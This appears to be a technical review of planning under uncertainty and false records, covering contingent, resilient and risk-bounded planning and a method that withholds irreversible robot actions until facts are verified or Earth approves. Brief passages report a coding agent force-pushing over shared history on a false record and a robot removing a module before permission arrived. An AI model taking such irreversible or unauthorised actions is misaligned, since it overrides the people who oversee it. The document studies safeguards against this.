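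Suppose the bridge report is false with probability 0.2 and the river report, independently, with probability 0.3. The mean time is then

$$0.8 \times 2.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 9 = 3.24 \text{ hours.}$$

If instead a single fault falsifies both reports with probability 0.2, and otherwise both are right, the mean is

$$0.8 \times 2.5 + 0.2 \times 9 = 3.8 \text{ hours.}$$

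The table compares this plan with four simpler ones. The means count a failed crossing as taking as long as a successful one.

| Plan | Mean time, independent errors | Mean time, single fault | Chance of failure, independent errors | Chance of failure, single fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 6 h | 6 h | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge, no inspection | 2 h | 2 h | 20% | 20% |
| Inspect bridge; if down, highway | 3.7 h | 3.7 h | 0 | 0 |
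| Inspect bridge; if down, ford without inspection | 2.9 h | 2.9 h | 6% | 20% |
| Inspect bridge; if down, inspect river, then ford or highway | 3.24 h | 3.8 h | 0 | 0 |

With a single fault, the river is always high when the bridge is down, so inspecting the ford wastes half an hour. The convoy does better to return to base at once, which also leaves half an hour to spare before the deadline. The full contingent plan has a branch for every combination of facts, so it only loses time. The harm is much greater for the plan that relies on an uninspected ford, because its chance of failure rises from 6% to 20%.

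### Adding branches where they gain most

A Mars rover's daily plan has about a hundred actions, each using an uncertain amount of time and energy, so the plan can't have a branch for every outcome. *Incremental Contingency Planning* (Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues, 2003) proposes starting from a "seed" plan that assumes average resource use and adding branches one at a time. The paper adapts this method, Just-In-Case planning, from an automated-telescope scheduler that added a branch wherever the schedule was most likely to fail.

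A rover's plan may need to branch before the point where it is most likely to fail, while the rover can still do something useful. Suppose the rover has 20 units of energy and two actions to perform, each using between 5 and 15 units. The plan is most likely to fail during or after the second action, but by then the rover has no energy left for a fallback.

At each possible branch point, Dearden and colleagues simulate the rest of the plan many times to find its expected value at each energy level and how likely each level is. They then estimate the value of the best available branch without constructing it, and add a branch where the expected gain is largest. The plan switches to the new branch at energy levels where it is worth more than the existing plan.

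In one example, a rover has finished the first of two actions. The second leads to a goal worth 5 points, but it can't start with less than 15 amp-hours of charge. Two smaller actions would achieve another goal worth 1 point and need only 5 amp-hours. The plan therefore branches to them when the charge is at least 5 but less than 15 amp-hours. The planner keeps adding branches until the plan is robust enough or time runs out. Each added branch improves the plan, but choosing the best single addition every time may not lead to the best plan overall.

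In *Online Plan Modification in Uncertain Resource-Constrained Environments*, Harris, Hawes and Dearden (2021) prepare plan fragments instead of complete branches. Their simulated underwater vehicle carries a fragment for each survey it might perform. If it has spare battery power, it adds another survey to the primary plan. If the estimated chance of finishing falls below a threshold set by the user, it drops low-value surveys. In tests, the method averaged 93.2% of a leading planner's reward per unit of battery.

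This approach also keeps the vehicle's behaviour close to the plan people approved before launch. Harris and colleagues cite a survey of expert operators in which unpredictable behaviour was the largest concern about adaptive planning, at 39.7%. The method needs many goals that the vehicle can drop independently, so it would not help a convoy with only one goal.

### Probabilities, and a limit on branches

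A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a planning problem with probabilities and rewards. Meuleau and Smith (2012), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, a paper that first appeared in 2003, define one as $(S, A, \Omega, T, R, O)$. The first three are the sets of states, actions and observations. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward, and $O(a,s',o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when $a$ leads to $s'$. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the planner updates its belief $b$ to

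$$b'(s') = \frac{O(a,s',o)\sum_s b(s)\,T(s,a,s')}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The best policy has the highest expected total reward up to some time limit, and it may branch after every observation. NASA had practical reasons to want fewer branches. Scientists and operators had to understand and modify the rover's plans, engineers had limited time to simulate them in detail, and the rover had little storage or bandwidth.

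Meuleau and Smith limit branching by adding a counter to the problem. Ordinary actions give the planner no information. A special action, "observe and branch", provides an observation and lowers the counter by one. Let $V_t^k(b)$ be the best expected reward from time $t$ onwards with belief $b$ and $k$ branch points left. If later rewards count in full, then

$$V_t^k(b) = \max\Big\{\max_a\big[R(b,a) + V_{t+1}^k(b_a)\big],\ \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\,V_t^{k-1}(b_o)\Big\}.$$

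Here $R(b,a)$ is the reward averaged over the belief, $b_a$ is the belief after action $a$ without an observation, and $b_o$ is the belief after observing $o$. The program first solves the case with no branch points, then uses that result to solve the case with one, and so on. If the convoy must be certain to arrive and its errors are independent, its best mean time is 6 hours with no branch points, 3.7 with one and 3.24 with two.

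In this version, $k$ limits the branch points on each path through the plan. To limit the total, the planner must also decide how to share the remaining branch points among the branches. With ten possible observations and three branch points left, it has 55 ways to do so. If it can instead divide the observations into any two groups, it has 3,066 options. If it must divide them by a threshold on a numerical reading, such as "battery at most 15", it has 27.

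On two small test problems the program was much faster than listing every possible plan. On a third, a 10-by-10 grid, it was slower, probably because it computed values for many beliefs that could never arise.

### A cap on the chance of failure

One way to make a planner avoid failure is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Approximability of Constant-Horizon Constrained POMDP* warns that the resulting policies are over-sensitive to the size of the penalty and tend to be too risky or too cautious. The convoy example with independent errors shows this sensitivity. If a journey that ends in a failed crossing counts as 6 hours, the plan with the lowest expected cost is to cross the bridge without an inspection, with a 20% chance of failure. At 7.5 hours, the best plan is to inspect the bridge but not the river, with a 6% chance of failure. At 11 hours, the best plan is to inspect both, with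 no chance of failure.

A chance constraint sets the acceptable risk directly. The planner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \pi, b_0) \leq \Delta,$$

where $b_0$ is the starting belief and $\Delta$ is the cap. With a cap of 10%, the convoy's fastest acceptable plan inspects the bridge and, if it is down, takes the ford without an inspection. With a cap of 5%, the convoy must inspect the river too.

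Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) present RAO\*, a search algorithm for POMDPs with a cap on risk. Engineers Ireland describes the cap as a risk budget that the algorithm uses up as it explores possible plans. The user of an underwater robot might accept a 90% chance of collecting all the readings but want a 99.9% chance of avoiding a high-speed collision. The algorithm quickly estimates the risk of each branch, and this estimate may be too low but is never too high. If the estimate exceeds the budget, the algorithm can discard the branch without losing an acceptable plan. The algorithm also works out which sensor readings or delays should trigger a switch to each fallback.

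Planning still takes a lot of computation because, as Ayton and Williams (2018) explain in *Vulcan*, the best action in one state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. The uninspected ford has a 30% chance of failure once the convoy is there, but it adds only 6 percentage points to the risk of the whole plan because the convoy needs it only when the bridge is down. Whether the ford is acceptable depends on how much risk the plan takes elsewhere. A plan can therefore meet a 10% cap on risk at the start and still contain a step that the drivers would refuse at the riverbank.

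*Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a system that prepares a library of manoeuvres and an initial plan before the journey. On the road, it looks up sequences of manoeuvres to keep the risk within bounds as other vehicles move.

All these guarantees depend on the probabilities in the model. If the planner assumes the two errors are independent but a single fault causes both, the plan it accepted at 6% risk has a 20% chance of failure, twice the 10% cap.

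### Observations that repeat the error

The contingent plan assumes that inspections are accurate. But "inspect the bridge" might mean opening the same camera feed that produced the original report. If that feed is false, it will show an intact bridge again. The convoy will then always take the bridge and never use the ford or highway branches, even though the bridge will be down 20% of the time. This is no safer than skipping the inspection, and it takes half an hour longer. Only the plan that takes the highway from the start is unaffected.

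If the inspection repeats a false report with probability $q$ and is otherwise accurate, the chance of failure is $0.2q$. This is at most 5% only if $q$ is at most 0.25.

Meuleau and Smith tested their program on a problem with unreliable observations. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening correctly identifies which one 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 6 points, opening the other loses 10, and listening loses 1. Listening once and then opening the door that seems safe earns 2.6 points on average, whereas opening a door without listening loses 2.

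A POMDP can represent an error shared by several observations if its states include the cause, such as whether the camera feed is compromised. The planner then doesn't count a second look at the same feed as further evidence. Cassandra can't make this distinction because it accepts any action whose description includes learning the state of the bridge, so whoever writes the descriptions must leave out inspections that rely on the suspect feed.

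Spacecraft must often act without help from the ground. *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (Cowing, 2025) presents a POMDP framework for choosing the order in which a spacecraft uses its science instruments. The framework handles complex and uncertain measurements with a Bayesian network, a graph of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Such a network can represent one fault that affects several instruments, but only if its designers include that fault.

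## Plans that always leave another way to the goal

A contingent plan has branches only for facts that someone has listed as doubtful, but an action can also fail for reasons nobody thought of. *Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, 2023) describes how to plan for failed actions without modelling the causes, such as an accident blocking a road or a petrol station being out of fuel when a vehicle arrives.

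K-resilient planning assumes that a failed action leaves the state unchanged and that the agent never tries that action again. A plan is K-resilient if, under these assumptions, the agent can still reach the goal after up to K failures. Ordinary replanning does not guarantee this, because a vehicle may discover that a road is blocked when it is at a place with no other way out.

### How many failures a state can survive

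Let $A$ be the set of available actions and $s[a]$ the state that results if action $a$ succeeds in state $s$. Aineto and colleagues define a k-resilient state recursively:

- A goal state is k-resilient for every $k$.
- Any other state is 0-resilient if some plan leads from it to the goal.
- For $k \geq 1$, a state $s$ that is not a goal state is k-resilient if the agent can take some action $a$ there such that $s[a]$ is k-resilient with the actions $A$, and $s$ is $(k-1)$-resilient with the actions $A \setminus \{a\}$.

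The last rule covers both results of trying $a$. If $a$ succeeds, the new state must still tolerate $k$ failures. If $a$ fails, the agent stays in the same state, with one fewer action available and one fewer failure to tolerate. A K-resilient plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and passes only through K-resilient states.

A k-resilient non-goal state must therefore offer at least $k+1$ different actions. If it offered only $k$, all of them could fail and leave the agent stuck.

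In a K-resilient plan, K is the number of failures that the plan survives in the worst case. In the relief convoy example, if we leave out time and inspections and accept both reports, the junction is 2-resilient because the convoy can try the bridge, then the ford, then go back and take the highway. The base is only 1-resilient because only two routes leave it, the road to the junction and the highway. The plan to cross the bridge is therefore 1-resilient. It would survive the loss of both the bridge and the ford, but no plan survives the loss of both routes out of the base.

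This definition does not include the time that failures take. If both crossings fail, the convoy gets back to base at hour 2 and reaches the hospital at hour 8, not counting any time it spent discovering the failures. The 9-hour deadline leaves one hour for discovering them.

### How RESPLAN rejects one route and accepts another

RESPLAN, the algorithm that Aineto and colleagues propose, finds K-resilient plans by calling a classical planner many times. It keeps a list of checks, each consisting of a state, the number of failures the agent must still survive there, and the actions that have already failed. The first check is whether the agent can survive K failures from the starting state with every action available.

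For each check, the classical planner looks for a route to the goal. If there is none, RESPLAN records that the state is not resilient enough, and later routes must avoid it. If there is a route and no further failures to allow for, the check succeeds. If there are still failures to allow for, RESPLAN adds two checks for every step of the route. One tests whether the state before the step can survive $k$ failures, and the other tests whether it can survive $k-1$ failures without that step's action. RESPLAN runs the newest checks first, so it works backwards from the end of the route.

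Aineto and colleagues illustrate this with seven locations, A to G, connected by road, rail and air. A traveller at A wants to reach G and to be able to survive two failures. These are the main steps:

| Location | Failures still to survive | Excluded connections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | route found: car A–B, train B–F, train F–G |
| F | 1 | train F–G | no route, so F is ruled out |
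| B | 2 | none | new route avoiding F: car B–D, car D–G |
| D | 1 | car D–G | route found: train D–G |
| D | 0 | car D–G, train D–G | route found: car D–F, train F–G |

The train is the only way from F to G, so a single cancellation would strand the traveller at F. RESPLAN does not need a separate check to rule out F when the train is available because, as Aineto and colleagues show, making one more action available can raise a state's resilience by at most one. F isn't even 0-resilient without the train, so it can't be 1-resilient with it, let alone 2-resilient.

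D is 2-resilient because it has a road and a railway to G as well as the detour through F. The detour can use F because the traveller goes there only after two failures, and the guarantee does not cover a third. RESPLAN then confirms B and A in the same way and returns the plan car A–B, car B–D, car D–G.

It returns only this primary plan, without fallbacks. An action's failure triggers the agent to exclude that action and plan again, knowing that another route to the goal exists. The agent therefore needs a working planner during execution.

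### Tests on 136 problems

Aineto and colleagues tested RESPLAN on 136 planning problems with K from 1 to 4, allowing 30 minutes for each problem at each value of K. They compared it with MyND, a planner for problems in which actions have several possible results. They translated each problem for MyND by giving every action a second possible result, in which the action fails and becomes unavailable but nothing else changes. A counter limited failures to K.

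| K | Plans found by RESPLAN | Plans found by MyND | Proofs by RESPLAN that no plan exists | Proofs by MyND that no plan exists | Problems RESPLAN left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 19 | 7 | 8 | 44 |
| 2 | 41 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 86 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 107 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 118 |

A third planner, FOND-SAT, found 13, 3, 0 and 0 plans and cannot prove that a problem has no solution. RESPLAN was clearly the best at finding plans, and at K = 1 it solved 63 problems in less than ten seconds. MyND was about as good as RESPLAN, or better, at proving that no plan exists. Aineto and colleagues attribute this to RESPLAN's search order, because RESPLAN can spend a long time proving that the end of a route is resilient before finding that an earlier part is not.

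The results also depend heavily on the choice of problems. Planning competitions supplied 106 of the 136 problems, in four domains with some redundancy, such as several vehicles that can make the same delivery. RESPLAN found 56 plans for these at K = 1, 12 at K = 2 and none at higher K. Every plan for three or four failures came from the other 30 problems, which Aineto and colleagues built with enough spare equipment to allow high resilience. They say that the competition problems become unsolvable as K increases, but the planners proved this for only a few. At K = 3, MyND proved 10 of the 106 unsolvable.

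The experiment measured how often and how quickly the planners found an answer. It did not run the plans with simulated failures or include false information.

In a doctoral paper with the same title, Rovetta (2025) describes unfinished work on helping the algorithm recognise unsolvable problems early by using landmarks, which are things that every successful plan must do. For example, if every plan must lift a crate and only two hoists can lift it, two failures can block the goal, so no 2-resilient plan exists.

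### Failures that change the state

Planning for a limited number of failures goes back at least to *Fault Tolerant Planning* by Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004). They give each action one intended result and a set of possible failures, which may change the state. An $n$-fault-tolerant plan reaches the goal in every execution with at most $n$ failures. They compare this to a twin-engined aircraft, which can recover from losing one engine but perhaps not both.

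Their method builds on fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, in which an action may have several results and the agent always sees which one occurred. A strong plan reaches the goal whatever the results are. A strong cyclic plan may repeat an action until it works, which assumes that the action will eventually work. A truck can't cross a fallen bridge by trying again, so Aineto and colleagues don't allow plans that rely on retrying.

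Many problems have no strong plan, because such a plan would have to handle any number of failures. Jensen and colleagues therefore add a failure counter to the state and model no further failures once it reaches $n$. For $n = 1$, their specialised algorithms produce a primary plan and a recovery plan to use after a failure. The algorithms build both plans backwards from the goal, and add an action to the primary plan only if the recovery plan covers every state that the action's failure could cause. Unlike RESPLAN, this method stores the recovery plan in advance. But Aineto and colleagues report that these algorithms could not solve even the smallest of their test problems.

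Jensen and colleagues also tested their algorithms on a model of a Belgian steel plant, in which a failed treatment breaks the machine permanently and the recovery plan has to reach the goal without it. For Deep Space One, a NASA spacecraft, they could include only two of the four errors in the original model, because the electrical system did not have enough redundancy to recover from the other two.

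Sometimes the agent must prepare for a failure before it happens. Domshlak (2013), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, describes a robot that starts without a spare tyre and may get a flat on some of the roads to its goal. Two places it can reach safely each have one spare. If the plan doesn't have to survive any flat tyres, the robot drives straight to the goal. To survive one, it picks up the spare that is on its way. To survive two, it first makes a detour to get the other spare too. In 29 of Domshlak's 30 test problems of this kind, no plan could cope with unlimited flat tyres.

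Limiting the number of failures also makes planning easier in the worst case. FOND planning without a limit can take exponential time. Domshlak proves that fault-tolerant planning with one intended result per action is PSPACE-complete, as is classical planning. Resilient planning is a special case, so it is also in PSPACE. If the number of failures is a fixed constant and every execution is reasonably short, the problem is in NP, as is classical planning with limited plan length.

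These plans can still branch after every action. If each step has one possible failure and every route has 20 steps, a plan may need up to 20 different continuations for one failure and 400 for two. Unlike a limit on failures, Bonet's limit on the number of branch points makes planning harder, because it restricts how the agent may respond rather than what can happen.

This advantage can disappear when the agent has to check its information. Inspecting the bridge has two intended results, because finding the bridge down is not a failure of the inspection. Domshlak shows that fault-tolerant planning with two intended results per action is at least as hard as FOND planning.

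### When a false record makes an action fail

A false record can cause an action to fail, as when the convoy reaches a fallen bridge that was reported intact. Aineto and colleagues include incorrect preconditions among their causes of failure. Excluding the failed action stops the planner from choosing the bridge again because of the same record. But the guarantee holds only if the agent notices every failure, failures leave the state unchanged, and at most K of them occur.

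An unnoticed failure does not trigger a fallback. Suppose the traveller's car from B to D never leaves, but a spoofed position signal shows it at D. The planner records the journey as a success. It then tries the car D–G, the train D–G and the car D–F, and all three fail because the traveller is still at B. One false value has caused three recorded failures, one more than the 2-resilient plan allows for. The planner has also excluded these three working connections, while still treating the failed car connection from B to D as usable.

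Some false records never make an action fail, so the agent has nothing to react to. If a report wrongly lists the river as high, the planner excludes the ford, and the agent never finds out that it was usable. If a record wrongly shows that the supplies have reached the hospital, the planner treats the goal as achieved and stops.

A failed action can also do damage. If a truck breaks through a weakened bridge deck, it is no longer at the junction and can't try the ford. Fault-tolerant planning can represent such damage, but the modeler has to describe it, and recovery must be possible. When there is a deadline, even a failure that only wastes time changes the state. Rovetta names time and resources as possible extensions of resilient planning.

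Common-cause corruption can produce more than K failures because K limits the number of failed actions, not the number of causes. Suppose a signalling fault stops every train in the seven-location network, and the car from D to G also fails. The traveller at D then can't reach G by road, by rail or by the detour through F, which also ends with a train. These two causes produce three failed actions, one more than a 2-resilient plan is designed to handle.

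K also depends on how the designer models the problem. If three trucks each have their own action for crossing the bridge, one fallen bridge can cause three failures. Listing "cross slowly" and "cross quickly" as separate actions gives the junction an extra alternative and a higher resilience, although the bridge is no safer. Aineto and colleagues suggest that designers could compare models of a problem by the resilience they allow, and prefer the one that allows more. That would be risky unless the designers also checked that the alternatives were independent.

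One remedy would be to change the recursive rule so that when an action fails, the agent also excludes every action that could fail for the same reason. K would then count causes of failure. If a flood could close both crossings, the convoy would go straight from the fallen bridge to the highway, which was also the best plan in the single-fault case. The planner would need data on which actions share a cause, and it would sometimes rule out a ford that was open.

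Shared causes can make more than K failures much more likely. If K is two and an agent tries ten actions that each fail independently 5% of the time, the chance of more than two failures is about 1.2%. If a single fault that occurs 5% of the time disables all ten, the chance is 5%.

A plan designed to tolerate up to K faults may still reach the goal after more than K occur, but this is no longer guaranteed. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* (Pineda, 2013) combines planning for a bounded number of faults with continual replanning. In tests on two domains, this combination could perform almost as well as the best possible policy even when there were more faults than the bound.

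*Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) treats thruster failures as random events and gives a guarantee about the probability of reaching the goal. Its planner chooses trajectories that reduce the risk of mission failure if thrusters fail later, whereas most fault-tolerant controllers react only after they detect a fault. The method allows several thruster configurations to fail independently. A shared fuel line that could disable them together would have to be modeled separately.

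### Robustness when the model is incomplete

Counting failures gives the same weight to likely and unlikely ones. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, instead measure how likely a plan is to work when the designer is unsure how some actions behave. The designer marks the preconditions and effects that an action might have and gives each a probability. With $n$ such marks there are $2^n$ possible complete models, called completions. The robustness of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the completions $D_i$ in which it reaches the goal:

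$$R(\pi) = \sum_{D_i:\ \pi \text{ reaches the goal}} \Pr(D_i).$$

If all completions are equally likely, a plan's robustness is the share of them in which it works. In one example, the first of a plan's two steps achieves the goal unless it needs a fact that is false at the start. The second might achieve the goal as a side effect. The plan fails only if the first step needs that fact and the second lacks the useful effect. If each of these conditions has probability 0.5, the robustness is 0.75. If the first step needs the fact with probability 0.9, the robustness falls to 0.55.

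To find robust plans, Nguyen and colleagues treat each uncertain precondition or effect as a fixed but unknown fact about the starting state. They then search for a conformant plan that succeeds with at least the required probability. The same method works for a doubtful record, since whether the bridge is intact is also fixed but unknown.

In their model, an action whose preconditions are false does nothing. The convoy could therefore follow one fixed sequence: drive to the junction, take the bridge, take the ford, return to base, take the highway. Once it reaches the hospital, the remaining steps have no effect. With the same error rates as before, stopping after the bridge gives a robustness of 0.8. Adding the ford raises this to 0.94 if the two errors are independent, but leaves it at 0.8 if a single fault causes both. Adding the return and the highway raises it to 1 in either case. This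 assumes that trying to cross a broken bridge is harmless.

Repeating an action does not make a plan more robust when the uncertainty comes from an incomplete model, because the result will be the same each time. *Planning in Incomplete Domains* (Robertson, 2012) gives the example of a printer module that may jam on A4 sheets. The designer doesn't know whether it will, because the manufacturer's specification is incomplete, but it will jam on either every A4 sheet or none. Robertson's planner, DeFAULT, looks for plans that fail under as few interpretations of the model as possible. It found better plans than a planner that ignored the gaps in the model, at a similar speed.

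The lunar robot that Huang and colleagues describe has a related weakness. Their proof that it eventually finishes its task holds only if actions can succeed when their listed preconditions are met. If a cause outside the model makes a breaker reset fail every time, the proof no longer applies.

More robust plans usually need more actions. In a logistics test problem from Nguyen and colleagues, two cities must exchange six heavy containers, three from each. Robots have to travel from the airport to load the containers onto trucks. Each city has one robot from each of several manufacturers. For each manufacturer, there is a 70% chance that neither of its robots can lift heavy containers; otherwise, both can. With five manufacturers, the planner needed 48 actions for a robustness of at least 0.3 and 66 for at least 0.4. Planning time rose from about 246 to 551 seconds.

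These figures overstate how many extra actions robustness requires, because the planner did not try to minimize the number of actions. With robots from $k$ manufacturers, the chance of success is $1 - 0.7^k$, which is 0.3 for one manufacturer, 0.51 for two and 0.83 for five, so no plan can reach 0.9 with only five. Two manufacturers are enough for a robustness of 0.4, but the 66-action plan used all five. When the problem included only one manufacturer, the planner reached 0.3 with 32 actions, and with two it reached 0.4 with 42. The increase from 0.3 to 0.4 thus requires about 10 more actions, not 18.

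The effect of a shared fault depends on whether the robots are backups for each other or must all work. Within one city, a second robot from the same manufacturer would not help, because it would fail whenever the first did. But the plan needs a working robot in both cities. With one robot in each, the chance that both work is 30% if they come from the same manufacturer and 9% if they come from different ones.

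## Actions that cannot be undone when records may be false

K-resilient planning assumes that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, so an agent that acts on a false record loses only the time it spent on the attempt. If a map wrongly shows a gate on a convoy's road as open, the drivers find it shut and turn back. The assumption does not hold if a truck falls into a river because a report about a bridge was false, since correcting the report will not recover the truck.

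Checking a fact before acting on it is worthwhile if $pL > c$, where $p$ is the probability that the fact is false, $L$ is the loss from acting on it when it is false, and $c$ is the time or other resources that checking takes, in the same units as $L$. If there is a 20% chance that the bridge report is false and an inspection takes half an hour, the convoy should inspect if a failed attempt would lose it more than 2.5 hours. Turning back at a barrier would take much less time than that, but the loss of a truck and its supplies would be serious enough to justify an inspection even if the report were far more reliable.

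### Which actions are irreversible

Huang and colleagues call an action irreversible if no sequence of reversible actions leads from any of its results back to the state before it. Their lunar robot has two such actions: removing a module from a live power unit, which permanently damages the connector, and handing over cargo at its destination, where the cargo locks in place. A human crew could replace the connector, so whether an action counts as irreversible depends on what the robot itself can do.

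Irreversible actions are not always harmful. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) gives examples from standard planning problems. In one, opening a lock is the only action without an inverse, yet it never creates a dead end. In another, each rock sample can be taken only once, so the goal becomes unreachable if the rover that takes it can't reach the lander. A false record of which rover can reach the lander could therefore be enough to lose the sample.

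Other actions can be undone, but only at a high cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) measure both the lowest and the worst-case cost of undoing an action. In their example, an online shopping agent can undo adding an item to a cart in one step. Once an order has shipped, restoring the cart means returning the item at a cost of 10, then finding it and adding it again, for a total of at least 12. The item may repeatedly become unavailable before the agent adds it, forcing another search each time, so the worst-case cost has no limit.

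Canonaco and colleagues ran automatic tests on 1,871 actions from benchmark problems. For 383 actions, they found a limit on the worst-case cost of undoing them. For another 506, they found a way back that eventually works but has no limit on its cost, and for 11 more, only a way back that might not work. They showed that 158 actions were irreversible and could not classify the other 813. Some of these 813 may be reversible at low cost, because the tests for a way back considered only the facts in an action's own preconditions.

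The labels people use to mark actions as reversible or irreversible are not reliable either. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 software tools that AI agents use. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, their draft rating differed from the one implied by the tool's own annotations. In their experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether the system had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since, so an action that can be undone at first may become irreversible later.

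### Three rules for acting on a doubtful fact

One rule, used by FF-Replan, is to act on assumptions and replan after a failure. This rule allows any action whose preconditions are not known to be false. Yoon and colleagues note that FF-Replan does nothing to avoid actions with a substantial chance of leading to a dead end. Huang and colleagues extend the rule from uncertain outcomes to facts that nobody has checked.

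The K-replanner, described in Bonet and Geffner's *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, builds plans by assuming the results of future observations. The agent does not act on these assumptions. It follows the plan only until an observation confirms or refutes one, then plans again. Each round either reaches the goal or settles a new fact. Because there are finitely many facts and settled facts stay settled, the agent eventually reaches the goal.

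The proof requires that the agent can get from any reachable state to any other, so that no action makes the goal unreachable. It also requires restrictions on what the agent may be uncertain about. The program solved 462 of 545 test problems, including some that required an agent to infer a monster's location from the smell in nearby squares. Bonet and Geffner warn that planning on optimistic assumptions is not always good, particularly when the agent cannot back up. Brafman and Shani use a similar rule, in which the agent follows a plan only while it is safe to do so.

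Asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), the method that Huang and colleagues propose, uses a different test for each class of action:

| Rule | Before a reversible action | Before an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | no precondition known to be false | no precondition known to be false |
| K-replanner | every precondition known to be true | every precondition known to be true |
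| AKR | no precondition known to be false, and only one attempt on each unchecked fact | every precondition known to be true |

Software agents that keep long-term records face the same choice. *StateWise* (2026) describes a coding agent whose stored record wrongly lists a branch as unprotected. The agent force-pushes to that branch, replacing the shared history with its own version. To prevent this, *StateWise* has the agent check and repair such records before it acts. *MemTX* (2026) uses an asymmetric rule like AKR's. It blocks irreversible actions, such as paying a refund, while the belief behind them is still tentative, but allows reversible ones. The rule prevents mistaken refunds only if the process that accepts beliefs is sound.

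### How AKR checks facts before acting

AKR starts by marking every fact outside the trusted knowledge as undecided. The planner may base a plan on the inventory record, but only observations and evidence from completed actions can establish whether a fact is true.

The program uses this evidence to mark each intended effect as verified, refuted or unverified, and does not accept the robot controller's signal that a movement has finished. For instance, it checks that the robot has picked something up by using the angle of the gripper, the height of the lift and the movement of the camera image. The evidence was conclusive in about two-thirds of judgments for picking something up, but in only 41% for removing a module.

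If a reversible action fails after relying on undecided facts, AKR adds those facts to a list and blocks further attempts that rely on them until an observation settles them. A false inventory entry can therefore waste one attempt, but it can't keep sending the robot back to the same empty shelf.

When the planner proposes an irreversible action, AKR looks for the cheapest set of observations that would settle its undecided preconditions $U$. If observation $\sigma$ costs time $c(\sigma)$ and must start by $w_\sigma$, the cost at time $t$ is

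$$c^*(U,t) = \min_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} c(\sigma_i),$$

where the observations together settle all of $U$ and each starts before its deadline. Telemetry is free, reading an item's serial plate takes 5.7 seconds, and a request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds.

The order of requests and readings can matter. Suppose the robot can send a request to Earth no later than 616.5 seconds into the mission, and at 614 seconds an action needs both a request and a plate reading. If the robot reads the plate first, it finishes at 619.7 seconds, too late to send the request. AKR tries the possible orders and would send the request first.

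### Repairing the lunar power unit

The repair begins when telemetry shows a tripped breaker on a power unit. A reset is reversible, so AKR allows it without further checks. The breaker trips again after three seconds because a module inside the unit has failed. The only spare in the inventory is unusable, and the other compatible modules are in live units.

Removing a module from a live unit would ruin its connector, so the mission's rules require permission from Earth. AKR represents this permission as a precondition that only a request to Earth can settle. The reply takes about five minutes, with 8.5 seconds for transmission and relay in both directions and 300 seconds for a flight controller to review the request.

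While the robot waits for a reply, it can take the failed module out of the tripped unit, because that unit has no power and the step is reversible. If the planner proposes removing the good module before the reply arrives, AKR withholds the action. Once Earth approves the removal and the resulting loss of the donor unit's connector, the robot removes the good module, installs it in the tripped unit and resets the breaker.

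The median successful repair took 807 seconds under AKR and 694 under the FF-Replan rule, which removed the module before Earth replied. In another set of runs, Huang and colleagues inserted a premature removal into the plan and had Earth refuse permission. AKR left the good module in place in all three runs and stopped when the refusal arrived. In two runs under the FF-Replan rule, the robot had already removed the module by then. A conventional pre-written procedure resets the breaker three times, then stops and asks Earth for new instructions.

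### Three theorems and their conditions

The first theorem states that AKR never executes an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however many records are false. It has these conditions:

- The trusted knowledge is true at the start.
- Actions change only the facts listed as their effects.
- Any fact that can change by itself is covered by telemetry, and does not change between the telemetry reading and the next action.
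- Observations and conclusive judgments are correct.

In the proof, the knowledge state starts out correct and every permitted update keeps it correct, so any precondition it marks as true is true. The guarantee therefore depends on the sensors and the action descriptions rather than on the planner, which is a language model in the full system. An action can still be unwise when its preconditions are true. For example, a rover may verify that it is beside a rock and then take the only sample, even though it cannot reach the lander. AKR would block this only if someone had listed access to the lander as a precondition.

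The second theorem gives the minimum time a policy must spend settling undecided preconditions. It applies to every policy that bases its decisions only on the time and the knowledge state, and takes irreversible actions only when their preconditions are known to be true. AKR spends exactly this minimum if no ordinary action could settle those preconditions as a side effect. If no sequence of observations or actions can settle them in time, no such policy can take the irreversible action for the rest of the mission.

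If every other hidden fact has at least one observation without a deadline, this result also supports a "certified hold", in which AKR stops and reports an irreversible action that no policy of this kind could still take.

The third theorem states that AKR eventually ends, either with the goal verified or in a certified hold. It requires the conditions above and a planner that finds a valid plan whenever one exists. A valid plan must also remain available throughout, and every action must have some chance of working and of producing conclusive evidence. If no action fails and all evidence is conclusive, AKR needs at most

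$$N = 4|P| + 2|A_{\text{sense}}| + N_x + 2$$

rounds of planning, where $|P|$ is the number of facts, $|A_{\text{sense}}|$ the number of observation actions, and $N_x$ the greatest number of changes that the robot did not cause. For the power repairs this is 1,523. In 1,000 simulated trials where actions sometimes failed, the median was 4 and the maximum 25.

The failed module makes every reset fail, so the power-unit repair does not meet these conditions. The evidence that AKR can complete the repair therefore comes from experiments.

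### Results when observations were correct

Huang and colleagues ran 254,000 fast simulated trials with a conventional search planner. They also ran 165 full-system tests in a physics simulator, mostly with a language model as the planner. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and at least one of its preconditions was false.

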